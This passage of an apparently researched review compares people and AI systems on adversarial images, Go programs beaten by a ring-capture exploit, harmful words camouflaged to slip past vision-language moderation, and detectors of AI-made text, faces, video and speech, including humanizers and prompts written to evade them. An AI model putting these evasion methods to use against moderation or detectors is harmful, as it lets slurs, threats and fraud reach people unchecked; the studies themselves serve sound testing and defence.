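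### Changes that do mislead people

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) provides strong evidence that people have weaknesses that attacks on ordinary networks miss. The researchers used networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which the developer attacks a network while training it and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. Such a "robust" network can still be fooled, but only by a larger change to the image.

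The researchers altered pictures of animals to fool ordinary and robust versions of the same kind of network. They showed people each altered picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The study had 119 participants. With the largest changes in the main comparison, built on a robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size built on the ordinary network barely affected people's answers.

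The limit here applied to the whole picture rather than to each pixel value. The attacker squared the changes, added them up and took the square root, which could not exceed 30. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart by this measure. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 30 would move every pixel value by about 20 brightness levels, more than the 16 that Veerabadran and colleagues allowed in their tests without time pressure. But the size of the changes alone can't explain the effect. People still recognized pictures with random changes of that size, and blending in part of a photograph of the target animal, up to the same limit, did not make them choose that animal.

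Brief viewing does not seem to explain the effect either, since the effect hardly changed between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, though no one had unlimited time. People did keep some advantage over a robust network, because it typically took about twice as large a change to disrupt their answers as often.

These results fit the pattern in the lie-detection experiments. An attacker who wants to mislead people needs a model that makes similar mistakes to people, and ordinary networks don't do this well. Gaziv and colleagues used no human responses to design their changes, so the robust network alone was a good enough model. People's resistance to the older attacks is therefore weak evidence that they would resist an attack designed for them.

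### Attacked images that no longer show their object

A person who calls an altered picture of a dog a cat may be right, because the picture may now show a cat. Experimenters usually count the original label as correct, which assumes that the attack left the object recognizable. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this assumption on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small images in ten classes, such as horses and ships.

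The researchers used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels. Their best network, which set a record in 2024, correctly labeled 93.68% of the 10,000 unaltered test images and 73.71% of the attacked ones. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then labeled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The researchers assumed that people would correctly label the 7,371 images that the network got right. On that assumption, average human accuracy across all the attacked images was 90.46%, which implies that people recognized about 64% of the images the network got wrong. GPT-4 recognized 44% of them.

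An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelers named the original object, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. They no longer showed the object in their label, so a perfect viewer would lose points on them. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the labelers gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others showed no clear object.

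| Images counted | Network | People (estimated) | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 attacked images | 73.71% | 90.46% | 16.8 points |
| The 9,273 left after removing invalid ones | 79.49% | 96.46% | 17.0 points |

People's estimated lead over the network on this test is 17 points. Assuming that people would score 100% puts the lead at 26 points, so more than a third of that supposed advantage comes from the scoring. But removing the invalid images does not shrink the estimated lead, because those images count against people as well as the network.

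The human scores are rough because they come from three people who knew the project and depend on an untested assumption about the other 7,371 images. The 96.46% is also partly circular because the researchers used the same people's answers to help decide which images to remove. These people scored under 90% on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, so some of the 727 were probably hard to recognize before the attack. The comparison also favors people because the attack was built against the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figures do not measure how people would do against attacks aimed at them.

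The network's score was a record in 2024, up from 71%, and current systems may score higher. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that larger networks and more training data would bring slow gains that level off near 90%, close to their estimate of human performance. Reaching that level with the methods of the time would have taken about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. They concluded that progress would require better training methods and network designs, and that a fair test would have to leave out the invalid images.

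### A losing strategy that beats superhuman Go programs

Image classifiers were roughly as good as people at recognizing ordinary pictures, so limited ability might explain why inputs designed to fool them worked. The board game Go allows a test of that explanation because some Go programs play far better than people. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a freely available program, learned mainly by playing against itself and now beats any human professional under normal conditions.

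Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97% of its games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

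The attacker plays badly and falls far behind early on. Meanwhile, it sets up a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding them with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and closes in. KataGo could usually save the ring with a few ordinary moves, but doesn't make them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changes that estimate only one move before it loses the ring, too late to warn anyone relying on it.

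Nothing on the board is hidden, and an expert on the research team described the trap in one typical game as easy for a human to see and avoid. A team member who was a novice at Go beat the attacker in both of their games. On a public server, the attacker played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of around 17 kyu, a novice's level. The expert learned the trick from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program. The expert even won after giving that program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

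More calculation did not remove the weakness. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour, it still lost 72% of its games. The researchers also took five positions from games it had lost and let it examine a billion positions for each, and it chose a losing move every time.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version that examined only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same version, even when that version examined 4,096 positions per move.

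Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had practiced on more ring positions. They trained another copy over nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. They also built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness. Newly trained attackers beat all three defenses, mostly with new forms of the ring.

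| Program attacked | Positions examined per move | Ring attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense (Wang and colleagues) | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some practice on rings (Wang and colleagues) | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice on rings (Tseng and colleagues) | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, also practiced on newer attacks (Tseng and colleagues) | 65,536 | 56% |
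| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense (Tseng and colleagues) | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer (Tseng and colleagues) | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. KataGo also learned to beat almost any attacker that did not change. But at least up to May 2024, it had not learned the general idea of a surrounded ring, which amateurs pick up easily. According to Tseng and colleagues, the differences between the attackers' rings look subtle to people, who find each ring about as easy to defend against as the last.

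The attackers also found an unrelated trick that won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when it searched 512 positions per move. They got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a spot where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing.

People's clearest win over a stronger machine is in Go, but every attacker had trained against programs. Even when it played people, the 2022 attacker chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo. Wang and colleagues suspect that a better model of human players would not have helped the attacker much, because its strategy carried over poorly even between versions of KataGo. An attacker that trained against people from the start might find different traps that people would miss.

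## Can people see hidden words, objects and movement that vision models miss?

The Go programs lost to traps in full view on the board, and vision models can similarly miss a word that fills a whole image and that almost anyone can read. In tests from 2025 and 2026, people read 96% to 99% of the words hidden in realistic scenes, while leading models read about 5% or fewer. Blurring or shrinking the picture first, or training a model on examples, closes much of this gap. Shapes visible only while they move remain harder for models.

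Most of the models in these tests are vision-language models, which take a picture or video together with a question and answer in words.

### How camouflage works

An object with the colors and textures of its surroundings is hard to find because no patch of it stands out. Biologists call this background matching. Disruptive patterning instead places strong contrasts across an object's edges, so a viewer sees unrelated patches and no outline. A third method hides a large shape in the arrangement of small details. In a village scene, for example, each house, tree and shadow looks ordinary up close, but together their light and dark areas form a letter.

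The best camouflage depends on factors including the observer's visual system, distance, lighting and how much the surroundings vary, according to *Optimizing colour for camouflage and visibility using deep learning*. Even so, some camouflage works on very different observers. Talas, Fennell and colleagues (2020), in *CamoGAN*, evolved patterns for artificial prey by training two neural networks against each other, one to produce the camouflage and the other to act as the predator. When people then searched for the prey, later patterns hid it better than earlier ones and also beat two established camouflage techniques. Lamdouar (2023), in *The Making and Breaking of Camouflage*, computed scores for how well camouflage works in existing image collections, and the resulting rankings largely agreed with people's.

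A good background match probably fools both people and networks because it removes differences that any observer would need, unlike the pixel-level changes in most adversarial examples. Hiding a large shape among small details is an intermediate case, because an observer can still find the shape if they can ignore the details.

Most of the hidden-shape pictures below come from Stable Diffusion, a program that turns a written description into an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. An add-on called ControlNet guides those steps so that the light and dark areas follow a template, such as a white word on a black background. A strength setting controls how closely the image matches the template.

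### Harmful words in ordinary scenes

Someone who wants to spread a slur or a threat may need to get it past moderation software while keeping it readable to people. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called CamHarmTI, with more than 4,500 posts. Each post contains a picture with one word hidden in it. The rest of a harmful sentence appears at the top or bottom of the picture, with a gap that prompts readers to look for the missing word.

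The researchers hid the words in three ways. In some pictures, parts of the scene form the letters, as when a family and its belongings on a beach spell "die". In others, objects such as seashells lie in the shape of letters. In the third kind, a program darkened parts of a finished picture by up to half. Four people who knew the pictures contained words examined 300 posts each. The researchers also tested 12 models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and fine-tuned two of the smaller ones. The table shows the share of hidden words each group read.

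| How the word was hidden | Four informed people | 12 models | Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects laid out as letters | 97% | 29–91% | 70% → 98% |
| Parts of the scene forming letters | 96% | 0–2% | 0.5% → 89% |
| Darkened areas | 98% | 2–9% | 5% → 76% |

Most of the models could read the same words easily as black text on white. (The abstract names ChatGPT-4o as the model that read 2.1% of the words formed by scenes, but the detailed results give that score to LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.3% to ChatGPT-4o.)

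Fine-tuning used only 500 pictures of each kind and changed only the part of the model that turns a picture into numbers. The model's knowledge of language stayed the same, so the original problem was in seeing the word. Adding three solved examples to the prompt barely helped, and larger versions of the models did no better than smaller ones.

The 96% to 98% comes from people who were looking for a word. Another 114 people judged six posts without being warned that the pictures might hide something. They recognized 64% to 89% of the posts as harmful, depending on the kind of picture and whether they used a phone or a computer. Some may have judged a post harmful without reading the hidden word. A model can also do this. LLaVA-1.5-13B called 39% of the posts with words formed by scenes harmful but read under 1% of the words. All six posts shown to people were harmful, so the experiment gives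 no false alarm rate.

The choice of pictures also favored people. Li, Zhou and colleagues selected them using a score that compared how often text-reading software found the word at full size and in a shrunken copy. They then checked by hand that people could read the word, so the test excluded pictures that fooled people as well as software. This selection is realistic for this kind of concealment, because the person posting wants people to read the word. It would be misleading for a message meant for only a few recipients, which its author would also want to hide from human moderators.

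### Shrinking the picture

People who cannot make out a hidden shape often squint or step back, which removes fine detail. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) removed detail for models by shrinking the picture. Their test, HC-Bench, has 112 images made with Stable Diffusion and ControlNet. Half hide a word, in Latin letters or another script, and half hide an object, such as a face or an animal.

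The researchers asked 11 models what each picture showed and whether it contained anything hidden. The models, which included o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, identified 0% to 5% of the words or objects. When a follow-up question named the right answer, the best score rose only to 11%. Telling the models to zoom in or out did not help. When the researchers shrank the pictures from 512–1,440 pixels to 32–128 pixels, the same models scored 91% to 100%.

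Li, Cai and Wang did not formally test people. They set ControlNet's strength between 1.2 and 1.4 because weaker settings made the hidden content invisible to people and stronger ones made the picture look unnatural. People can therefore presumably see the hidden content in these pictures, but HC-Bench has no human score to compare with the models' 0% to 5%.

Shrinking works because it averages out much of the scene's texture while preserving the hidden letter's average darkness. Suppose the letter makes its part of a picture 10 brightness levels darker on average, while the texture varies from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 40 levels, four times the letter's effect. Shrinking the picture from 1,024 pixels across to 64 replaces each block of 16 by 16 pixels with its average. If neighboring pixels vary independently, averaging 256 of them divides the texture's standard deviation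 by 16, to 2.5 levels. The letter is still 10 levels darker, which is now four times the standard deviation. The gain is smaller in practice because neighboring pixels in real scenes tend to be alike.

In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the missing human test and found evidence for this explanation. They hid digits, letters and Chinese characters in scenes made with ControlNet and in artificial textures such as stripes. Ten people read 99% of the characters in both kinds of image. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 3% to 5% in scenes and 1% to 29% in textures. Unexpectedly, Qwen3-VL-8B read 49% of the small characters hidden in textures but under 1% of the large ones.

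The researchers then examined which parts of a picture most influenced an image-processing network of a kind that many such models contain. When the characters were plain on a white background, nearly all of the most influential areas lay on the characters. When the characters were hidden, only 60% of those areas did, but this rose to 88% after the researchers removed fine detail and shrank the picture.

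To remove detail, the researchers used a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves of light and dark. Waves that repeat only a few times across the picture carry its large shapes, and waves that repeat many times carry its texture, so the researchers discarded every wave above a set number of repeats. No single limit suits characters of all sizes, so they made three versions, with limits of about 6, 12 and 25 repeats, and shrank each by a different amount. They gave the models these three versions along with the original. Scores rose to between 42% and 82% for characters in scenes and between 59% and 89% for those in textures.

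The human participants also looked at the background details first. They found the characters by squinting or viewing the picture from farther away, adjusting how much they did so for each picture. Prompting the models to imagine doing this changed their scores very little. In this test, much of the human advantage came from being able to change the view, which the models could not do on their own.

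### Shapes that exist only in motion

Shrinking cannot help when no single image contains the shape. Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, made 451 videos in which every frame looks like random black and white dots. Most of the videos use two dot patterns, A and B, and move them in opposite directions. At position (x, y) in frame t, the video shows

A(x, y + vt) inside the hidden shape, and B(x, y − vt) outside it

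where v is the speed of the dots. A viewer who pauses the video sees only noise, but when it plays, the dots that move together stand out as a word or an object. In the remaining videos, which hide moving scenes, some dots move while the others stay still.

In a test called SpookyBench, six people identified 98% of what the videos showed, while all 29 models in the main comparison, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%. The researchers designed the videos to remove the cues within single frames that models usually rely on, so the test in effect targeted models, though it was not an attempt to sneak anything past a moderator.

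A model may receive only a few frames from each second of a video, which could make the task impossible. In a smaller experiment, three people's scores fell from 96% at 30 frames per second to 59% at 10 and 0% at 1. But four models, including GPT-4o, scored 0% at every rate up to 30, so missing frames do not explain their failure. The researchers did not vary the frame rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its score is harder to interpret.

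Training did not help either. Two models fine-tuned on 400 of the videos still scored 0%. Two other vision networks, trained only to detect whether a video contained a moving shape, did no better than guessing. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the designs of current models prevent them from using this kind of information. But 400 videos is a small training set, and much more training might have produced a different result.

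Software can extract the information. The researchers used an older kind of program to estimate how each part of a picture moves from one frame to the next, then outlined the areas that moved differently on the frames. With these lines, GPT-4o identified 56% of the words and 83% of the objects, or 59% overall. It still recognized only 4% of the moving scenes, where the outlines were broken. The paper also cites earlier work by Tangemann and colleagues, in which a model of the brain's motion-sensitive cells matched people at picking out shapes made of moving dots, while 40 neural networks built to estimate motion failed.

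Newer models still have trouble with time in ordinary videos, where nothing is hidden. *TimeBlind* (2026) gives examples of leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, missing a change of speed, miscounting repetitions or confusing the order of events. These mistakes do not show how such models would do on moving dots, but they give little reason to assume the problem has gone away.

### Which gaps have closed

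Large gaps that shrink after training also appear with camouflage by color. In *ChromouVQA*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) used pictures like the dot plates in color-blindness tests and asked questions that involved reading, counting and comparing the hidden shapes. Ten people answered 88% correctly, while GPT-4o, the best model without special training, answered 20%. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on matched pairs of images, teaching them to represent a camouflaged shape much as they represent its plain silhouette. The best of the three reached 61%. It beat people at ordering shapes by size (93% to 85%) but was still far behind at identifying shapes (48% to 90%).

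| Test | People | Models without help | Models with help | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words formed by scenes (Li, Zhou and colleagues) | 96% | 0–2% | 68–89% | Fine-tuning |
| Hidden words and objects (Li, Cai and Wang) | Not tested | 0–5% | 91–100% | Shrinking |
| Characters in scenes (Tu and colleagues) | 99% | 3–5% | 42–82% | Blurred and shrunken copies |
| Colored dots (Zhang and colleagues) | 88% | 2–20% | 57–61% | Fine-tuning |
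| Moving dots (Upadhyay and colleagues) | 98% | 0% | 52–59% | Marking moving edges |

People no longer lead on some tasks in which a network trained on similar pictures chooses from a known list of answers. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, tested such a network on three collections of scenes with hidden digits, items of clothing or animals, each with ten possible answers. The network scored 85.5% on clothing, against 74.6% for people, and 97.6% on animals, against 93.0%. On digits, it scored 96.0%, against 96.7% for people. An ordinary fine-tuned network from 2025 had already beaten people on clothing and animals.

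Chen and Soydaner developed a system to find hateful symbols and slurs hidden in pictures. Qu and colleagues had earlier found that six moderation programs recognized at most about a quarter of such pictures. The new system makes seven versions of each picture and of each entry in a library of known symbols and slurs, including a blurred version, a high-contrast one and several that separate a figure from its background. For each picture, it learns how much weight to give each version, then looks for the closest match in the library. A separate component decides whether the picture is harmful. On new pictures, the system caught 96% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones, all of which hid a digit. It did worse on unfamiliar kinds of symbols, so a newly invented symbol would be more likely to get through.

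The gap is also small or absent for strong patterns once a suitable tool has processed the picture, as results on HC-Bench show. But shrinking the picture is less dependable than its HC-Bench scores suggest. When Chen and Soydaner tried it on the same benchmark with a much smaller model, accuracy fell from 17% to 3%.

In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested shrinking on fainter patterns. It let a model name only 3% of the faintest hidden objects and 9% of the faintest words. They then trained a small network to reconstruct the template that had guided ControlNet, and showed the reconstruction to the same model. Across all pattern strengths, the model's accuracy rose from 6% to 60% for objects and from 3% to 62% for words. On the faintest patterns, it reached 45% for objects and 28% for words.

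Those remaining errors may not mean that people would do better. Liu and colleagues did not test people, and their faintest patterns used a ControlNet strength of 1.0. Li, Cai and Wang had found that people could not see hidden content below 1.2, so at 1.0 the network may already detect more than people do. The two groups used slightly different versions of the image generator, however, so the threshold may not be exactly the same for both sets of images.

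False alarms are a larger obstacle to using these tools. When the model could answer that nothing was hidden, the reconstruction method correctly named 36% of the faintest objects but also reported hidden objects in 5% of ordinary photographs. At that rate, a platform that checked a million ordinary photographs would get about 53,000 false alarms. Shrinking did worse, naming under 1% of the objects and giving false reports in 11% of the photographs. Nobody knows how often people would raise false alarms, because every picture in the tests where people read hidden words contained them.

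An attacker can also attack the tool itself. Liu and colleagues used the kind of gradient calculation that produces adversarial examples to change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels. This cut their method's accuracy on the faintest objects from 43% to 9%. They did not check whether people could still see the hidden objects.

General-purpose models used without any of this help still trail people badly in the latest results. The newest ones with scores on hidden characters appear to be GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stronger models have since come out. A model that can edit images could in principle blur or shrink a picture itself. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) gave Gemini Flash models tools for this, as well as for cropping and drawing, and tested them on a range of optical illusions. The models rarely used the blurring tool. They also sometimes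 ignored what their tools revealed. For example, a model would draw a straight line beside a curved one and then report that the curved line was straight. The paper gives no score for hidden patterns, so it is unclear how much the tools would help with them.

More recent models have been tested on a related task, using photographs that put people at a disadvantage. In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 650 real photographs that people tend to misread, for example because a shadow looks like an object. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61% of the questions about them correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 59%. The researchers chose these photographs because they mislead people, and the photographs do not hide messages, so the scores are weak evidence about whether people or models are better at finding a hidden word.

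### Marines against a detection robot

A well-known story about camouflage in the field is an anecdote, not a controlled experiment. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defense analyst Paul Scharre retells an account by Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a robot to detect people by having US Marines walk around it. They then challenged eight Marines to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for about 300 meters, two crept up under a cardboard box while giggling, and one dressed as a fir tree.

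A human guard would almost certainly have noticed Marines giggling inside a box, but the test didn't include a guard for comparison, and the Marines were trying to fool only the robot. They knew what it had trained on and chose ways of moving that were probably not in its training data. The story also omits how often the robot raised false alarms and whether it could have learned to detect the new tricks after a few more days of training.

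## Who is better at recognising AI-made text, images, video and speech?

Recognising AI-made media means judging whether a person or a program produced the whole thing, rather than finding something inside it, as with camouflage. People who often write with chatbots recognise AI-made articles about as well as the best commercial detector, while others do little better than guessing. Students also performed at chance on AI-made faces, while one program scored 97%. People have beaten video detectors trained on other kinds of footage, and they performed about as well as detectors on synthetic speech from around 2021.

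### Five readers and 300 articles

Russell and colleagues tested readers in five rounds that were meant to get harder. Each round paired 30 human-written articles from American newspapers and magazines with 30 AI-generated articles on the same subjects.

Of the five freelancers the researchers tested first, one, who edited AI-written text every day, was almost perfect, and the other four did little better than chance. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the expert's, and all four did well on the same articles. Their results are stronger evidence that experience matters than the first expert's, because the researchers chose them for their experience, not their scores. None of the five experts was trained or told which of their verdicts were wrong.

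The table gives the share of AI articles each detector caught in each round and the share of all 150 human articles it wrongly flagged. GPTZero and Pangram are commercial programs.

| Detector | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, told to evade | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Average single expert | 93% | 94% | 95% | 79% | 74% | 6% |
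| Pangram (version for reworked text) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 97% | 100% | 77% | 47% | 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 97% | 57% | 87% | 23% | 2% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 93% | 60% | 73% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-4o with the experts' guide | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 3% | 10% |

The vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles, an AI article that o1-Pro had written under a plain prompt. But people did not clearly beat the best program, Pangram, which also caught 149 of the 150 AI articles. Pangram wrongly flagged four human articles and the vote flagged none, but that difference is small enough to be chance. Over the five rounds, Pangram did better than any single expert.

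In the last round, the researchers paid each expert $45 for a list of the signs they looked for, combined the lists into a guide, and told o1-Pro to write articles that would get past a detector following it. Four experts caught between 26 and 30 of the 30 articles, and the fifth caught none. The majority vote still caught all 30. Since the fifth expert was always wrong, at least three of the other four had to be right about every article, so their nine misses must have fallen on nine different articles. If their misses were independent, that would happen only about 37% of the time, so a repeat of the experiment would probably let at least one article through.

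These articles reduced the accuracy of most of the programs more than that of the people they were meant to fool. In the lie-detection experiments, by contrast, stories rewritten to fool one judge had little effect on the other. One likely reason is that the guide did not accurately reflect how the experts judged articles. They still noticed signs that it had not removed, such as too many people with titles like "Dr." and "Prof."

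The results for GPT-4o support this explanation. With the guide and instructions to reason step by step, GPT-4o caught 87% of the plain o1-Pro articles but only one of the 30 evasive ones. This failure is unsurprising, because o1-Pro wrote the evasive articles to get past a program that followed the guide. The experts' success on the same articles suggests that they knew more than they had written down, or could apply their knowledge more flexibly.

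### How rewriting defeats text detectors

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. The basic quantity is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of words, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to word i given the words before it. (In practice, models work with pieces of words.) If every word has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity because language models mostly choose words that other language models also rate as likely. Binoculars compares the perplexity with a second number, which measures how unlikely one model rates another's predictions. This keeps AI text on an unusual subject from looking human.

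Replacing predictable words with less predictable ones can get a text past a detector that looks for predictable text. Paraphrasing GPT-4o's articles cut Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate to 57%. It did not help against the expert readers, who mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their correct explanations for paraphrased articles, up from 70% for the originals. Paraphrasing apparently made the text harder for a program to predict but added words that the readers associated with AI.

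Companies now sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors will classify it as human-written. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, examined 11 of them, using outputs from October 2026 that a public leaderboard had already run through seven commercial detectors. The detectors gave the median humanizer's texts an average 77% probability of being human-written. The figure was 96% for the best humanizer and 13% for the worst.

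Humanizing AI text to evade detection can alter its details. Each humanizer changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the texts that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, and some were harmless, but an editor who checks a text against its sources might catch an error even when the style shows no sign of AI.

Wang, Zhu and Chen also ran their own test on 92 passages of US government prose. Each passage had an AI version with the same content, which an open humanizer then rewrote. The table shows the AUC for telling the human originals from each kind of AI text. Jev is a general-purpose model that returns a probability for each possible answer to a question, in this case who produced the text.

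| Detector | AI versions | After the humanizer |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| RADAR (trained to resist paraphrasing) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Binoculars | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Humanizing made the text harder for Jev and RADAR to recognize but easier for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, the two detectors based on perplexity. On the 38 newest passages, for which two models from 2026 wrote the AI versions, Binoculars scored 0.37 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.39. Both scores are below chance, which means the detectors tended to rate the AI text as more human than the human text. Wang, Zhu and Chen do not know why. They cite an earlier benchmark in which the same two detectors caught 91% to 94% of text that AI had written from scratch, but only 15% to 31% of human text that AI had rewritten.

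Jev's lead comes with a high false alarm rate. At its natural threshold of 50%, it flagged 24% of the human passages. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 57% of the humanized texts.

In this test, the AI followed instructions to open most sentences with phrases such as "Additionally" and "Furthermore", hedge often and end with a tidy summary. Readers like the experts in the 2025 study would probably recognize such prose quickly, but Wang, Zhu and Chen did not test human readers. The articles in the 2025 study came from models released in 2024, so its near-perfect scores may not hold for the models and humanizers of late 2026.

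### Faces and videos

The better detector's 97% on faces in the study by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues is partly due to how the researchers chose the images. StyleGAN2 generated the fakes after training on the same collection of photographs that supplied the real faces. The researchers then discarded fakes with visible flaws, such as warping. This removed clues a person could have used, but probably left the statistical traces that a detector can measure. The selection had much the same effect as concealment aimed at people, although nobody was trying to conceal anything. The researchers also chose detectors already known to work on this type of generator. The weaker of the two, which analyzes an image's frequencies, scored 79%.

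The students labelled 31% of the fake faces and 33% of the real faces as fake. Their average AUC was 0.53, but individual scores ran from 0.31 to 0.92. With 100 faces of each kind, guessing would give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.04, half of what the researchers observed. A score of 0.92 is about ten standard deviations above chance. At least one student could therefore tell the faces apart, and some others consistently judged the fakes to be more real than the real faces. None of the traits the researchers measured, including analytical thinking and digital literacy, predicted who would do well.

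In the second experiment, 1,901 other students judged 70 ten-second videos and were right 63% of the time. The two programs scored 49% and 39%. The switch from still images to video may not be the only reason people did better than the programs this time, because two other things changed between the experiments. Neither video program had trained on the collection the videos came from, and the researchers selected the videos for lighting, sound and framing without removing fakes that had visible flaws. In Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*, the psychologist Natalie Ebner, a member of the team, says the team is still trying to learn what people and machines each rely on.

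Postiglione and colleagues had each person judge 60 clips of around 30 seconds. As described earlier, people outscored machine detectors 74% to 61% on a standard benchmark and 78% to 54% on home phone videos. People also had higher AUCs (0.82 against 0.69 and 0.85 against 0.58), so a better choice of threshold does not fully explain their lead.

The fakes were varied, but nobody had built them to evade detectors. The benchmark's fakes came from ten techniques that either swap a face or make it move differently. For the phone videos, the researchers used five settings of a free face-swapping program to imitate what someone without technical skill might do. The project grew out of a US judge's request for a deepfake of himself chopping wood, with a moving camera and his face often partly hidden. Both people and detectors struggled with that harder case.

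The average score of the 95 detectors also understates the score a careful user could get. The researchers trained 32 designs on three collections of videos, and only one was the benchmark's own training set, so about two-thirds of the detectors were tested on kinds of fakes that they had not trained on. Even so, if the 95 scores follow a bell curve, about one in six detectors beat the average person on the benchmark.

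Poor footage affected people and detectors differently. On the benchmark, people's accuracy rose from about 67% when the face was small to 87% when it was large, while the detectors' rose from 61% to 69%. Image noise and color balance were more consistently related to the detectors' accuracy than to people's. On the phone videos, people were less accurate when facial expressions were exaggerated, but the detectors were not.

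### Lightly altered images

Ordinary editing can also defeat detectors of AI-made images. Succinct Labs' *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, which followed a plan registered in February 2026, tested seven commercial detectors on pictures that could be used for fraud, such as receipts, damaged cars and parcels at a front door. Five recent image generators had created or edited the pictures. The best detector, TruthScan, caught 95% of them, but four of the seven caught less than half.

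The researchers then rotated, cropped, blurred and compressed AI-made pictures and added noise, without tailoring these changes to any detector. In the paper's main comparison, the three best detectors fell from 98% to 36%, from 90% to 11% and from 90% to 13%. The starting rates don't match the same detectors' overall scores, so the comparison seems to cover only some of the pictures. The size of the drop also depended on which generator made the pictures, and TruthScan remained usable on altered pictures from Google's Gemini.

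Succinct Labs argues that software should use cryptography to prove which photographs are genuine instead of trying to detect fakes. Its results are good evidence that these detectors are fragile, but little evidence about whether people would do better. The main text reports no test of people on the altered pictures. The number of altered pictures matches two versions of every image from two generators, which leaves no altered genuine photographs, so a detector that flagged every blurry picture would have done well.

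### Synthetic speech

Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, had 1,212 people each listen to 20 clips from one of three research collections. Three people judged each clip. Individuals were right 65%, 71% and 81% of the time on the three collections. At least two of the collections date from 2021, so these figures measure how well people recognize older synthetic voices.

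The researchers compared the majority vote of three listeners with the average of four detectors trained on the same collection they were tested on. The detectors led by 4 points on one collection and 2 on another, and people led by 12 on the third. The third collection contained celebrities, so listeners may have been comparing the clips with voices they remembered. Its fakes also all came from a single voice-cloning program, whose output may have been easier to recognise.

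The second collection had 1,700 fake and 1,700 genuine clips. People and machine detectors differed only slightly in performance on it, but they differed more in how they made mistakes.

| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of three listeners | 67% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Average of four detectors | 84% | 28% | 1.6 |

The d′ values, calculated from the counts in the paper, are nearly equal. The detectors caught more fakes mainly because they flagged clips more readily. A detector with a 28% false alarm rate would be unusable at that threshold in a bank's call center, where most callers are genuine.

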